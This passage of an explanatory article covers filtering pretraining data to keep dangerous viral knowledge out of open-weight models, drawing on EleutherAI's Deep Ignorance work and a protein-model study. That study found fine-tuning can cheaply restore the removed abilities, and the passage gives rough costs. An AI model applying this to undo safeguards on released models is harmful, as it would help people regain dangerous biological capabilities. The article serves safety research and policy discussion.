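| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The price rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it kept rising in proportion to the number of parameters, the price for a model a hundred times larger would still be less than $8,000. This estimate extrapolates a long way from models that the team trained only once each.

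Those prices exclude the work of finding and preparing the data. This makes little difference for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could matter much more for written instructions that only a few experts have. The tests also measured how well the models predict viral proteins in general, not how much they would help someone make a dangerous virus.

More encouragingly, the models learned about each family of viruses mainly from that family's own sequences, and filtering out some families had little effect on the rest. Governments or database operators might therefore be able to restrict data on the most dangerous families without making models much worse at studying others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need this kind of control over data, or control over access to the model itself. Controlling access would mean giving up open release.

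Another approach, which Maiwald and colleagues describe but did not test, is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights, and keep the complete model for trusted users. But here too, someone with the right data could presumably retrain the published version to restore the knowledge.

### Who developed the safeguard

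EleutherAI released its first language models in March 2021 and published *Deep Ignorance* more than four years later. In a post about the research, the group explained why the effect of filtering had gone unstudied for so long. Few academics or non-profits could afford to pretrain models. Companies had the money and skill, but they also had commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data private. EleutherAI had no such reason for secrecy, and falling hardware prices had made the work possible. The contract for the pretraining runs still cost $476,000, about a sixth of the group's annual budget.

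This is a plausible effect of the profit motive on what companies publish, rather than on how much care they take. OpenAI had built filters for GPT-4o before EleutherAI published anything on the subject. EleutherAI added a method that others could examine, with an unfiltered model for comparison. Commercial secrecy didn't stop every company from publishing, though. O'Brien noted that Anthropic had published a study soon afterwards that reached similar conclusions by a different method.

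EleutherAI had outside help with this work, too. Seven of the paper's ten authors listed AISI as an affiliation, including Casper, who led the attacks on the models. Biderman had the original idea, and O'Brien, then at EleutherAI, led the filtering. CoreWeave donated the processors the group used to develop its filters. As with GPT-NeoX-20B, outside support makes it hard to credit the result to the absence of a profit motive.

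The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own reason to take part. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open-weight models the "lifeblood" of open research but warns that they carry unique risks. A safeguard that survives release would let a government keep the research benefits with less of the danger. AISI staff also worked on the protein study, which showed that someone could undo that safeguard with few resources.

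EleutherAI released 18 models from the project, including the unfiltered one, with copies saved at different stages of training so that others could study the effects of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues justified the release partly by noting that the models were weaker than existing open ones, but they withheld the documents that the filters had removed. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the code they had used to restore the missing abilities.
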